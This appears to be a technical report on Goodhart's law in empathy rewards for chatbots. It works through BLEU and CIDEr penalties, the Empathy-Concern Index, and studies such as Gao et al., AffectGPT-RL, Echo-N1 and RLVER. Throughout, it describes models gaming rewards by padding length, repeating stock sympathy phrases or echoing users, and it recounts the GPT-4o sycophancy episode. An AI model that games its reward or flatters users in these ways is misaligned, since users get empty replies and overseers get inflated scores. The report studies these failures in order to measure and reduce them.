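A developer who saw only replies with zero or one stock phrase would conclude that the score works, since both columns go up. From the second phrase on, the columns move in opposite directions, which is called extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says it is hard to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

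The same tradeoff can make the highest-scoring of twenty drafts worse than an average one. That draft had 0.84 points of extra quality and 3.34 points of extra phrase use. If each point of phrase use displaces half a point of help, and the score doesn't reflect the loss, the draft loses 1.67 points and ends up about 0.8 below average. Picking the highest score is worse than picking at random whenever each point of phrase use displaces more than a quarter of a point of help.

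*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. Its model has several attributes that people value, limited resources that force trade-offs among them, and a proxy that covers only some of them. If optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. In the paper's example, a recommendation system can affect advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Four equal values of 5 give a total of 20. If the system puts everything into the first two attributes, each reaches about 7.1, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

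The theorem assumes a trade-off, which here would be between stock phrases and specific help. A chatbot with no length limit can keep all its specific help and add the stock phrases, so the user loses only some reading time. A short reply on a phone screen fits the assumption better because the phrases take up room that specific help could use.

### Where the pressure comes from

A score can separate from the quality it measures without anyone deceiving. Selection alone produces regressional and extremal Goodhart, and even adversarial Goodhart requires only that someone has a different goal. In practice, the pressure on a score comes from three main sources.

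Developers put pressure on a score when they use it to choose among versions of a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the evaluations and user tests, then began withdrawing it within days. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the users' approval.

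Writers and vendors apply pressure when they aim at a metric that someone else has published. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways developers undermine a benchmark: training on data that includes its questions, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to the tastes of its raters. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives an example of the third. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The entry was "an experimental chat version" that wrote long, effusive answers full of emoji. The model Meta released was less effusive and later ranked far down the leaderboard. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but a customer who looked only at the ranking would still have been misled.

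A Burger King worker whose headset detects "thank you" may start saying it with every order. Even if the worker means it each time, the phrase no longer helps a manager tell which workers are considerate.

Reinforcement learning applies pressure automatically, so a phrase can spread without anyone noticing or wanting it. Suppose a stock phrase that earns reward appears in 2% of a model's replies, and each round of training doubles the odds that a reply contains it. After ten rounds, it appears in about 95%. The GPT-4o update involved this kind of pressure too, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve. If a reward combines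 acknowledgment with useful help, acknowledgment is probably easier to improve.

Acknowledging someone's feelings is partly a means of helping them, but in a long conversation, a chatbot that earns points for sympathy on every turn could have an incentive to keep sympathizing and put off the advice that would end the conversation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar incentive in an artificial environment where a proxy gives even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. The policy with the highest average reward stays at that goal, because reaching the final goal brings one large reward followed by a long wait.

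### The rise and fall of a learned reward

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized chat models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

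The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's, using a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *d* as its square root, the gold score for picking the best of *n* answers followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage.

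Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors can't explain why the gold score fell, because the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as quality did in the example with twenty drafts. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy trained on ordinary answers, where longer ones tend to be better, may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the scores probably separated without deliberate manipulation.

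The gold model is a proxy for people, and the experiment didn't measure empathy. Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much extra preference data helps. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term by only about 40%, so a developer who wants to optimize much harder without losing quality needs far more data.

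Lambert's list of recurring signs of over-optimization in early chat models includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model…" and "Certainly!", along with repetition, hedging and too many apologies. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized model does earn higher rewards, even on new questions, so testing it on held-back questions won't expose the problem if the same reward model scores the answers. The list rests on observation, and over-optimization may not explain every bad habit of the period. One well-known model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and Lambert attributes such refusals largely to developers' excessive caution at the time.

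## Penalties for repetition, length and poor fit

Repetition is the easiest habit on Lambert's list for a program to detect. Translation researchers had a way to penalize it by 2002, and some empathy scores now include similar penalties.

### Clipping in translation and image captions

BLEU, a metric that IBM researchers developed for machine translation, compares a program's translation with one or more human translations. At its simplest, it calculates the share of the program's words that also appear in a human translation. Suppose the human translation is "The cat is on the mat" and the program produces "the the the the the the the". All seven words appear in the human translation, so the program would score 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means it counts a word only as many times as the word occurs in the human translation. "The" occurs twice there, so the score falls to 2/7.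 BLEU applies the same rule to sequences of two, three and four words.

Clipping alone would still reward very short translations, since the one-word translation "the" scores 1/1. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty, which Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, likens to a "cheating detector". If a translation of *c* words is shorter than its reference of *r* words, BLEU multiplies its score by exp(1 − *r*/*c*), which is about 0.007 for "the". BLEU has no separate penalty for long translations, because unmatched extra words already lower the share of matches.

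Papineni reported that BLEU scores had correlations with human judgments of 0.99 for translations from Chinese and 0.98 for Arabic. But *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced a metric for image captions, notes that BLEU scores match human judgments poorly for individual sentences. This matters for chatbots because a reward has to rate replies one at a time.

The CIDEr metric also compares a program's output with human versions, and it gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in other captions. Its developers expected people to game it, so they published a hardened version, CIDEr-D, in the same paper. The basic metric sometimes favoured long captions that repeated high-confidence words. To reduce this effect, the developers added a length penalty. The score is multiplied by exp(−*d*²/72), where *d* is the difference in words between the caption and the reference. This factor is 0.61 for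 a difference of six words and 0.14 for twelve. A program could still repeat a high-confidence word until the caption reached the right length, so they also added clipping. They stopped treating the singular and plural of a word as the same, so captions had to use the correct form. The two versions ranked captions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

CIDEr-D still had no penalty for captions that stop in the middle of a phrase. When *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) used it as the reward for a captioning model, most of the gains in score came from trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a", which appear in many human captions. Counting the end of the sentence as a word fixed this, because a caption that breaks off after "with a" then contains a sequence that is unlikely to appear in any human caption.

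Models trained on CIDEr-D also repeated words to bring their captions up to the length of the reference. *CIDEr-R* (2021) traces this to the length penalty, which treats a six-word difference the same whether the reference has ten words or forty. The revised metric relaxes the penalty for longer references, so a six-word difference multiplies the score by 0.70 for a ten-word reference and by 0.98 for a forty-word one. It also penalizes repetition separately. In both cases, the weakness became apparent only after someone trained a model on the metric.

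### The Empathy-Concern Index

A live chatbot has no human reply to compare its own with, so a program can't use a reference to decide how many apologies are too many. The index in *ER-EDF*, called the Empathy-Concern Index, has to set its limits in other ways. Its base score *S* is the average of empathy minus distress weights described earlier. Three factors between 0 and 1 then adjust this score:

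index = *S* − |*S*| × (1 − repetition × length × context)

When *S* is positive, this is the same as multiplying *S* by the three factors. The longer formula is needed for negative scores. If *S* is −0.10 and the factors multiply to 0.25, multiplication would raise the score to −0.025, so a bad reply would benefit from being repetitive. The longer formula lowers the score to −0.175.

The repetition factor is

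repetition = number of different lexicon words / total occurrences of lexicon words.

Four copies of the stock phrase B, "I understand how you feel", contain the same two listed words four times each, so the factor is 2/8. But "I'm sorry, sad, heartbroken, sympathetic and concerned" keeps a factor of 1 if all five emotion words are in the lexicon, because none is repeated. The useful question "Are you frightened of the doses, or frightened of shouting at him again?" gets a lower factor, 1/2 on the toy list, because it repeats "frightened" to draw a distinction.

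The length and context factors depend on how much empathy the situation seems to call for. The program starts from the speaker's emotion, which has a code *V* for how negative it is and a code *A* for how intense. *V* is 1 for negative emotions, 0.8 for mixed, 0.45 for neutral and 0.3 for positive ones. *A* is 1 for high intensity, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low. The expected intensity of empathy is then

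*E* = 0.10 + 0.35 × (0.65*V* + 0.35*A*).

For an angry speaker, both codes are 1 and *E* is 0.45. Sadness counts as a low-intensity emotion, so *E* is 0.38, and the expected empathy is lower for a grieving speaker than for a furious one. *E* is 0.29 for joy and 0.25 for a neutral remark. *ER-EDF* also limits *E* to between 0.12 and 0.55, but no combination of these codes reaches either limit.

The target length is 12 + 24*E* words. A reply of *n* words has a length factor of 1 up to the target, and beyond it

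length = exp[−(*n* − target) / 12].

For an angry speaker the target is 22.8 words, and a 40-word reply gets a length factor of about 0.24, however useful it is. A target this short makes some sense in *ER-EDF*, which concerns spoken conversation and where the models are prompted for one or two short sentences. It would be much less suitable for a chatbot that explains how to manage someone's medicines.

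The context factor limits the density of empathic language, which is the average empathy weight per word. There is no penalty while the density is at or below *E*. Above that,

context = exp[−(6 − 4*E*) × (density − *E*)].

The table applies all three factors to the toy replies. It assumes that the daughter's message is labeled "angry" and that the toy words have no distress weight. The pharmacist tip is "A pharmacist can put his tablets in a box with a section for each dose, so you needn't count them."

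| Reply | Words | Average | Repetition | Length | Context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (specific reply) | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B (stock phrase) | 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B four times | 20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, then B | 25 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, then B four times | 40 | 0.225 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.02 |
| A, then the pharmacist tip | 40 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.006 |
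| "Sorry" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The penalties stop the crudest tricks. Adding B four times to reply A now lowers the score, and the score for the single word "Sorry" falls from 1 to 0.10. But B said once passes all three checks and still scores eight times as high as the specific reply. Adding B to A still doubles A's score, while adding the pharmacist tip cuts it to about an eighth. A developer who tuned a chatbot on this score would have reason to remove the advice and keep one stock phrase.

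The context factor improves the index by penalizing replies with more empathy than the situation calls for. When a neutral speaker asks when the pharmacy opens, for example, B's factor falls to 0.48. But the factor only compares the density of empathic words with an emotion label, so B gets the same score whether an angry speaker is upset about her father's pills or an overcharge on her phone bill. *ER-EDF*'s prompt tells its models to stay grounded in what the speaker said, but nothing in the index measures whether they do. The factor also doesn't penalize replies with too little empathy for the situation.

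The researchers chose all the constants in these formulas by hand. They also took the speaker's emotion from the labels in the dataset. A live system would have to predict it, and the speech models fine-tuned for this task in *ER-EDF* identified it correctly between 43% and 66% of the time. A wrong prediction would change both the target length and the permitted density.

### Does the index agree with people?

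To validate the index, the researchers asked people which of two replies was more empathetically appropriate and compared their choices with the index's rankings. They did the same for Emo-BERT, a reference-based measure that compares numerical representations of emotional words.

| Measure | Agreement with people's choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy-Concern Index | 68.5% | 0.035 |
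| Emo-BERT | 75.5% | 0.223 |

The rank correlation measures whether a larger advantage on the score goes with a greater chance that people prefer the reply. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For the index, it was close to zero and not statistically significant.

A score can agree with people two thirds of the time and still have almost no correlation with their choices if one side of the comparison usually wins. Suppose people prefer a new system's reply in 80 of 100 pairs, and a score also favours the new system in 80 of the pairs, but chosen at random. They will agree on the new system in about 64 pairs and on the old one in about 4, for 68% agreement. Something similar may have happened in *ER-EDF*. In its main human evaluation, people preferred the new system's replies about 80% of the time, and the index gave the new system a higher average in nine of ten comparisons.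 If the validation used the same pairs, a rule that always picked the new system would have agreed with people more often than either measure did.

*ER-EDF* concludes that agreement above 68% confirms all three of its measures as valid stand-ins for human judgment, though it gives the most weight to Emo-BERT. That conclusion seems too generous to the index. The old system scored higher on the index in only one comparison, which tested a speech model called Step-Audio 2 mini on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. The index fell from 0.0311 to 0.0287, although people preferred the new replies 90.9% of the time. That percentage is based on only a couple of dozen judgments, but the preference is lopsided. The validation also covers the index as a whole, so it doesn't establish whether any of the three penalties made it more accurate.

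Emo-BERT is also limited because it needs a reference reply. The researchers generated two sets of references with a language model, and for one set they prompted it to use warm, validating language. A high Emo-BERT score therefore partly reflects a reply's resemblance to this style.

### A model that listed too many emotions

Hand-made replies can show where a penalty fails, but not whether a model would learn to exploit those failures during training. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could observe this in *AffectGPT-RL*, which used reinforcement learning to train a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip. The task is to recognise emotions rather than respond to them, but the reward depended on a list of emotion words, and the model learned to add more of them.

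The model can use any words, so the scoring program first groups words that mean nearly the same thing. It treats "happier", "happy" and "joyful" as one word, then uses an emotion wheel, a chart that places specific emotions within broader categories, to assign each word to a category. It compares the model's categories with those in the human labels. Precision is the share of the model's categories that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct categories that the model found. The score combines them as

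F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

averaged over five different emotion wheels.

Suppose the human labels fall into three categories and the model has found two of them, with no errors. Its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. Adding five synonyms of words already on the list doesn't change F1, because the program merges them. Adding a word from a new category raises F1 to 1 if the guess is correct and lowers it to 0.67 if not, so a guess raises F1 on average if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. The model produced long lists with many redundant words, which were slower to generate and harder to read.

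Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three length penalties. Each penalty equals 1 until the number of predicted words, *p*, exceeds the number of true words, *t*. The last column gives the penalty for nine predicted words and three true ones.

| Penalty | Formula | Three true, nine predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 / (*p* − *t* + 1) | 0.14 |
| Medium | *t* / *p* | 0.33 |
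| Loose | log *t* / log *p* | 0.50 |

The strict penalty halves the reward when the model lists one extra word. The loose penalty's formula, taken literally, is the harshest of the three when there is only one true emotion. Since log 1 is 0, it removes the whole reward as soon as the model lists a second word.

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the strict one also caused the reward to deteriorate, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. Test scores were 67.60 with the strict penalty, 67.79 with the medium one and 68.05 with the loose one. Averaged over three training runs each, the scores were 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00, in the same order, so the penalties differed little in accuracy.

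The version without any penalty had the highest test score, 68.39, compared with 62.52 for the original model before reinforcement learning. The test used the same scoring method as the reward, so it couldn't penalize the long lists. The researchers found the problem by reading the model's responses.

The length penalties reduced accuracy by less than a point here, which is encouraging. But each formula depends on the true number of emotion words, which human annotators had supplied for every training example. A reply to the daughter has no comparable number. A developer could limit each reply to one acknowledgment, but would have to justify that limit separately, just as the 22.8 words in *ER-EDF* would need justification.

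Adding more terms to a reward can also make a model perform worse. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several combinations in *AffectGPT-R1*, an earlier version of the same work. Rewarding accuracy and correct output format gave a test score of 66.49. Adding three more rewards, including one for consistency between the model's reasoning and its answer, lowered the score to 59.53, below that of the original model. The researchers attribute the drop to interference between the rewards.

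### Measuring repetition across replies

A penalty on a single reply can't detect a chatbot that says the same thing to everyone, and neither can the single-reply ratings that Lee and colleagues criticised. Researchers therefore report separate diversity measures, usually to check a finished system rather than as part of its reward.

*Distinct-n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a system's pooled replies, divided by the total number of such sequences. If a chatbot gives the 22-word stock reply from the beginning of this report to 1,000 people, it uses 19 different words among 22,000, so its distinct-1 score is about 0.0009. The score tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur, so systems need to be compared on similar amounts of text.

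*Self-BLEU* uses BLEU to score each reply against the system's other replies as references, so a high score means that the replies resemble one another. A chatbot that always gave the same reply would get the maximum of 1.

The *moving-average type–token ratio* measures repetition within a reply. A program counts the different words in each stretch of ten consecutive words, divides by ten, and averages over all the stretches. The fixed window keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. Phrase B written four times in a row scores 0.50, and the specific reply to the daughter scores 1. The stock reply, which a chatbot could send to anyone, scores 0.90. It wouldn't stand out among the models in *ER-EDF*, whose average scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.98.

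A *generic-reply rate* is the share of replies that match a list of rules for formulaic answers. *EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) also counts every reply of four words or fewer as generic. Its measure would therefore flag "Frightened of wrong doses?" but miss a longer stock reply whose wording didn't match a rule.

*ER-EDF* used the type–token ratio to check whether its gains in empathy had made replies more repetitive, and found that diversity had stayed similar or risen. It also measured how much of the variation in a system's replies the speaker's emotion could explain. This share rose for all five models on both datasets, in one case from 0.39% to 1.20%, which suggests that the replies had become somewhat more responsive to emotion. But a program with one fixed sentence for each emotion, similar to the hypothetical one Lee and colleagues described, would score 100%, because the emotion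 label would determine every reply.

*EmoStance* is a sharper test of what developers can learn from diversity measures, because people's judgments disagreed with the generic-reply rate. The system predicts what emotional attitude a reply should take, such as reassurance or shared excitement, and uses the prediction to steer a language model. Jin and colleagues compared it with seven other systems built on the same underlying model. Under the rules, 42% of EmoStance's replies counted as generic, compared with 2% for the underlying model without steering and 0.6% when that model was prompted for an emotional response.

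Yet in blind comparisons, people who expressed a preference chose *EmoStance* 75.9% of the time when asked which reply used the details of the conversation more specifically, and 73.5% of the time when asked which would make the speaker feel more seriously responded to or understood. These figures combine all seven comparisons, and only the overall advantages over two of the systems remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One of those two, APTNESS, had the lowest generic-reply rate of all, 0.2%, but lost 73.5% of the comparisons in which people had a preference.

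Jin and colleagues explain that their rules can detect short or formulaic wording but not whether a reply responds to what the speaker said. They still describe *EmoStance*'s high rate of flagged replies as a real limitation of its wording. People found no clear improvement in how natural its replies sounded, or in how template-like or otherwise problematic the phrasing was. The researchers also warn that the diversity measures can't show that a system is more empathetic. The measures can give different results. *EmoStance* and the prompted model had almost identical Self-BLEU scores, 0.680 and 0.679, although the rules flagged about seventy times as many of *EmoStance*'s replies.

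## Empathy scores learned from data and used as rewards

The rules that flagged *EmoStance*'s replies as generic couldn't detect whether a reply addressed what the speaker had said. A classifier trained on human labels might do better, because the labelers had read both sides of the conversation.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Training starts with message-reply pairs that annotators have labelled, for example as showing no, weak or strong interpretation. The classifier assigns each pair three probabilities, one for each label, that add to 1. If it gives the annotator's label a probability of *p*, its loss on that pair is −log *p*, which is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss.

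This procedure rewards correct labels, whatever evidence the classifier uses to reach them. If replies with "must be" in them usually have high labels, relying on that phrase reduces the loss. Uneven data makes such shortcuts more attractive. Sharma and colleagues trained the EPITOME classifiers this way in 2020 and published the part of their data that came from mental-health forums on Reddit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, give the number of pairs at each level:

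| Mechanism | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2,037 | 895 | 152 |
| Interpretations | 2,604 | 104 | 376 |
| Explorations | 1,626 | 114 | 1,344 |

A classifier that never detected an interpretation would be right 84% of the time. Among the 480 replies that contain an interpretation, a classifier that labeled every one "strong" would be right 78% of the time, without distinguishing "I understand how you feel" from "This must be terrifying". Labeling every exploration "strong" would be right 92% of the time, so a classifier could do well just by looking for questions.

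The EPITOME classifiers receive the user's post, although they lost little accuracy without it. Other empathy classifiers receive only the reply, so the same reply scores highest for every user. A policy trained only on such a score isn't rewarded for using anything the daughter wrote, and it could get the maximum score by finding one sentence and sending it to everyone. An ordinary accuracy test may not expose this problem, because people rarely post the same caring sentence under unrelated messages.

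### Rewarding a match with a person's reply

A developer can discourage a policy from piling up empathy by rewarding a particular amount of it. Ma and colleagues do this in a method called EmpRL. They trained one classifier for each EPITOME mechanism on the Reddit data, with both the conversation and the reply as input. For each training conversation, these classifiers first label the reply that a person wrote. The policy then earns more the closer its own reply comes to the same three levels:

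reward = exp(−*L*), where *L* = −log *p*₁ − log *p*₂ − log *p*₃

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the classifiers' probabilities that the policy's reply has the same levels as the human reply. The formula equals the product of the three probabilities.

Suppose the human reply has a weak emotional reaction, a strong interpretation and no exploration. If the policy's reply matches each level with a probability of 0.9, its reward is 0.73. Adding "What happened next?" might lower the probability of matching on exploration to 0.1 and the reward to 0.08. More empathy therefore doesn't always raise the reward, a clear advantage over adding up points. But the policy only has to match the levels, not the content. "This must be terrifying" could earn as much as a sentence about the doses and the two arguments, provided the classifiers rate both as strong. The method also needs a human reply for every training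 conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested EmpRL on EmpatheticDialogues. They measured how well the empathy levels of each system's replies matched those of the human replies. They also asked three graduate students from their team to rate 100 replies per system from 1 to 5 without knowing which system wrote which reply.

| System | Match with human levels | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| CASE (an older specialised system) | 64.72 | 2.27 |
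| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.79 | 4.19 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.74 | 3.20 |
| EmpRL | 69.43 | 3.73 |

The same classifiers calculated the match and supplied EmpRL's reward, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked as designed. The raters also judged EmpRL more empathetic than Llama 3, but they preferred ChatGPT. In direct comparisons with ChatGPT, EmpRL won 10%, lost 44% and tied the rest. On the automatic measure, ChatGPT was level with CASE, which the raters scored almost two points lower.

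Ma and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's advantage to its size and its training on human feedback. A likely reason the measure missed this advantage is that the human replies are a modest standard. One of them reads "I bet! That sounds like fun", and a more thoughtful reply could lose points for being at a different level. ChatGPT's replies were also formulaic. Ma and colleagues found that 47% of them restated the emotion and then added information, a pattern they expect users to find monotonous.

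### Five rewards for a therapy model

If one classifier is too narrow, a developer can combine it with other scores. Zhang and Ive (2025) did this in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* with GPT-2, a small, old language model that a clinic could run on its own computers. They intend the model to suggest replies to therapists, not to talk to patients unsupervised. They fine-tuned it on dialogue from *In Treatment*, a television drama about therapy, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward that had five components.

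| Component | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality | 1.1 | No excessive repetition or meaningless text |
| Emotional alignment | 1.2 | The model labels its own reply with the emotion in the dataset |
| Contextual relevance | 1.1 | The reply is similar to the user's message |
| Empathetic content | 0.7 | An empathy classifier, given only the reply, rates it highly |
| Sentiment | 0.7 | The wording is positive |

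The paper states that this combination "explicitly solves the problem" of reward hacking, in which a model's reward rises while its replies get no better. It gives generic empathy and repetitive phrases as examples. The design is sensible, since "I understand how you feel" might score well with the empathy classifier but should lose points for relevance.

The most impressive result is for emotional alignment. After reinforcement learning, the model labelled its replies correctly 99.34% of the time, compared with 92.29% before and 66.96% for the original GPT-2. However, most of the therapists' lines in the dataset are labelled "neutral", and Zhang and Ive report that the model overfitted to that label. If 95 of 100 lines were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would be 95% accurate. Zhang and Ive also point out that restraint is often good practice, because an effusive reply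 such as "you're so brave" could make matters worse for someone having flashbacks. But this part of the reward checks only the one-word label that the model writes after its reply, so the model can earn the points without changing anything a patient would hear.

Zhang and Ive had GPT-4o-mini grade 100 sample replies from each version of the model on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Before reinforcement learning | After |
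|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic rapport | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Active understanding | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| Relevance | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Practical helpfulness | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| Professional appropriateness | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Emotional validation | 1.53 | 1.64 |

All the scores stayed below 2, which the judge's instructions define as "below average". The judge may have been too harsh, since a manual check found around 20 samples that deserved higher scores. Practical helpfulness rose by only 0.01. The original GPT-2 had scored 1.02, so nearly all of the improvement came from the earlier fine-tuning.

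The relevance component also produced a new kind of empty reply, one that restates the user's message. A program converts the message and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. A word-for-word copy of the message would earn the maximum score of 1. GPT-2 sometimes replied "So you're not sure how to respond?" to a user who didn't know what to do about an ex's constant texts. Counsellors also restate what clients tell them, but usually to check their understanding or to move the conversation on. The text-quality component apparently didn't catch the restatement because it checks for repetition within the reply.

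Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight. A lower weight would reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose relevance runs from 0 to 1, the echo gets 0.9, and "You could wait to answer until you know what you want from them" gets 0.5. If the two replies score the same on everything else, the echo leads by 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 at the current weight of 1.1. Cutting the weight to 0.5 reduces the lead to 0.20, but the echo still scores higher because no component rewards useful suggestions.

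The generic replies also remained. In one sample, a user has flashbacks from an accident and the model replies, "Do you want to talk about it?", the same sentence that ends the stock reply to the daughter. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, so some of these weaknesses may come from the model rather than the reward. A stronger model would write better sentences, but training would still reward the same things.

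### A more accurate reward model that was easier to game

Reward hacking also occurred with a much larger model, a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained in *Echo-N1*. They compared two kinds of reward model for empathy. A scalar reward model takes a conversation and a reply and returns a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *Echo-N1*, it infers the user's personality and current needs from the conversation, then judges whether the chatbot's reply is better than a reference reply.

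The researchers trained the scalar and generative models on the same pairs of better and worse replies. On new pairs from the same source, the scalar model picked the better reply 98.00% of the time and the generative model 93.30%. On pairs with replies from a different chatbot, the figures were 78.29% and 69.00%. The generative model's test was stricter because it had to pick the better reply whichever one came first. Still, a developer looking only at these figures would probably have chosen the scalar model.

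The learned score failed almost immediately as a reward. Within a few training steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. The better replies in the training pairs were typically longer, and a manual check confirmed that longer replies often were better. Length was a useful clue to quality in ordinary replies, but it stopped being one once the chatbot could raise its reward by writing more, as Goodhart's law would predict.

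With the generative model, the reward grew steadily without spiking. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of written reasoning, because that training run also used reference replies and a separate reward for sounding human. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two other changes on the scalar model.

The first test replaced the raw score with the probability *p* that the chatbot's reply was better than a good reference reply. This delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it.

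Replacing *p* with a binary reward, which is 1 if the reply beats the reference and 0 if it doesn't, also delayed reward hacking. A binary reward removes the incentive to pad replies that already win, but strengthens it for replies that narrowly lose. For example, padding that raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the continuous reward by 0.35 but leaves the binary reward at 1. Padding that raises *p* from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the continuous reward by only 0.10, but increases the binary reward from 0 to 1.

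To reward the chatbot for sounding human, the researchers trained one judge that received only the reply and another that also received the context. The reply-only judge was slightly better at telling human sentences from machine ones (90.83% against 89.45%) and far better on a set of difficult examples collected from earlier reward hacking (90.6% against 31.3%). But when they used it for training, the chatbot produced natural-sounding sentences that made little sense in the conversation, so only the judge with context was usable. For both empathy and human-likeness, the reward model with the better test results was the worse one to train on.

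The finished chatbot, Echo-N1, succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the model it was built from succeeded in none. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations and had also written the graded replies used to build the empathy reward, so its preferences could have influenced both the training and the test. The researchers' analysis of the conversations also found that Echo-N1 was better at helping users rethink a problem than at responding to their feelings, even though it was trained on an empathy reward.

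### Rewards from simulated users

Echo-N1's training rewarded one reply at a time. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a chatbot for how a simulated user felt at the end of a conversation.

A language model plays the user. It receives a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, which might be that the daughter wants someone to tell her she isn't a bad person. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. If the last score is *e*, then

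reward = *e* / 100.

A conversation in which the score goes from 40 to 45, drops to 38 and finishes at 70 would earn 0.70. The chatbot can therefore ask a briefly uncomfortable question without losing reward if it leads to a higher final score. Scoring each reply separately would discourage such questions.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 scenarios. They tested it on an emotional-support benchmark and on everyday chit-chat, both with simulated users. In one version of the training, the model had to write its thoughts before each reply.

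| Model | Emotional support | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained without written thoughts | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Trained with written thoughts | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The trained model almost matched GPT-4o on emotional support but remained well behind on chit-chat. Some of what it learned was probably specific to the benchmark, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. Its score fell to 59.6 when the simulated users were more reserved and demanding, partly because that test was harder.

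Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because every change follows from written reasoning about the persona and the conversation. A developer can check that reasoning for mistakes, which isn't possible with a bare number. But there is no known correct answer to compare the score with. The reward is a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel, so it is only a proxy for a real user's reaction. In earlier work, the score correlated strongly with an established questionnaire on helping relationships and with empathy ratings. This supports using it to compare chatbots, but the correlation may not hold once chatbots are trained to raise the score.

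The variety of personas gives some protection, because a chatbot can't do well by pleasing only simulated users who want advice if others want to vent. However, if DeepSeek-V3 tends to overrate a phrase, every persona it plays could overrate it too.

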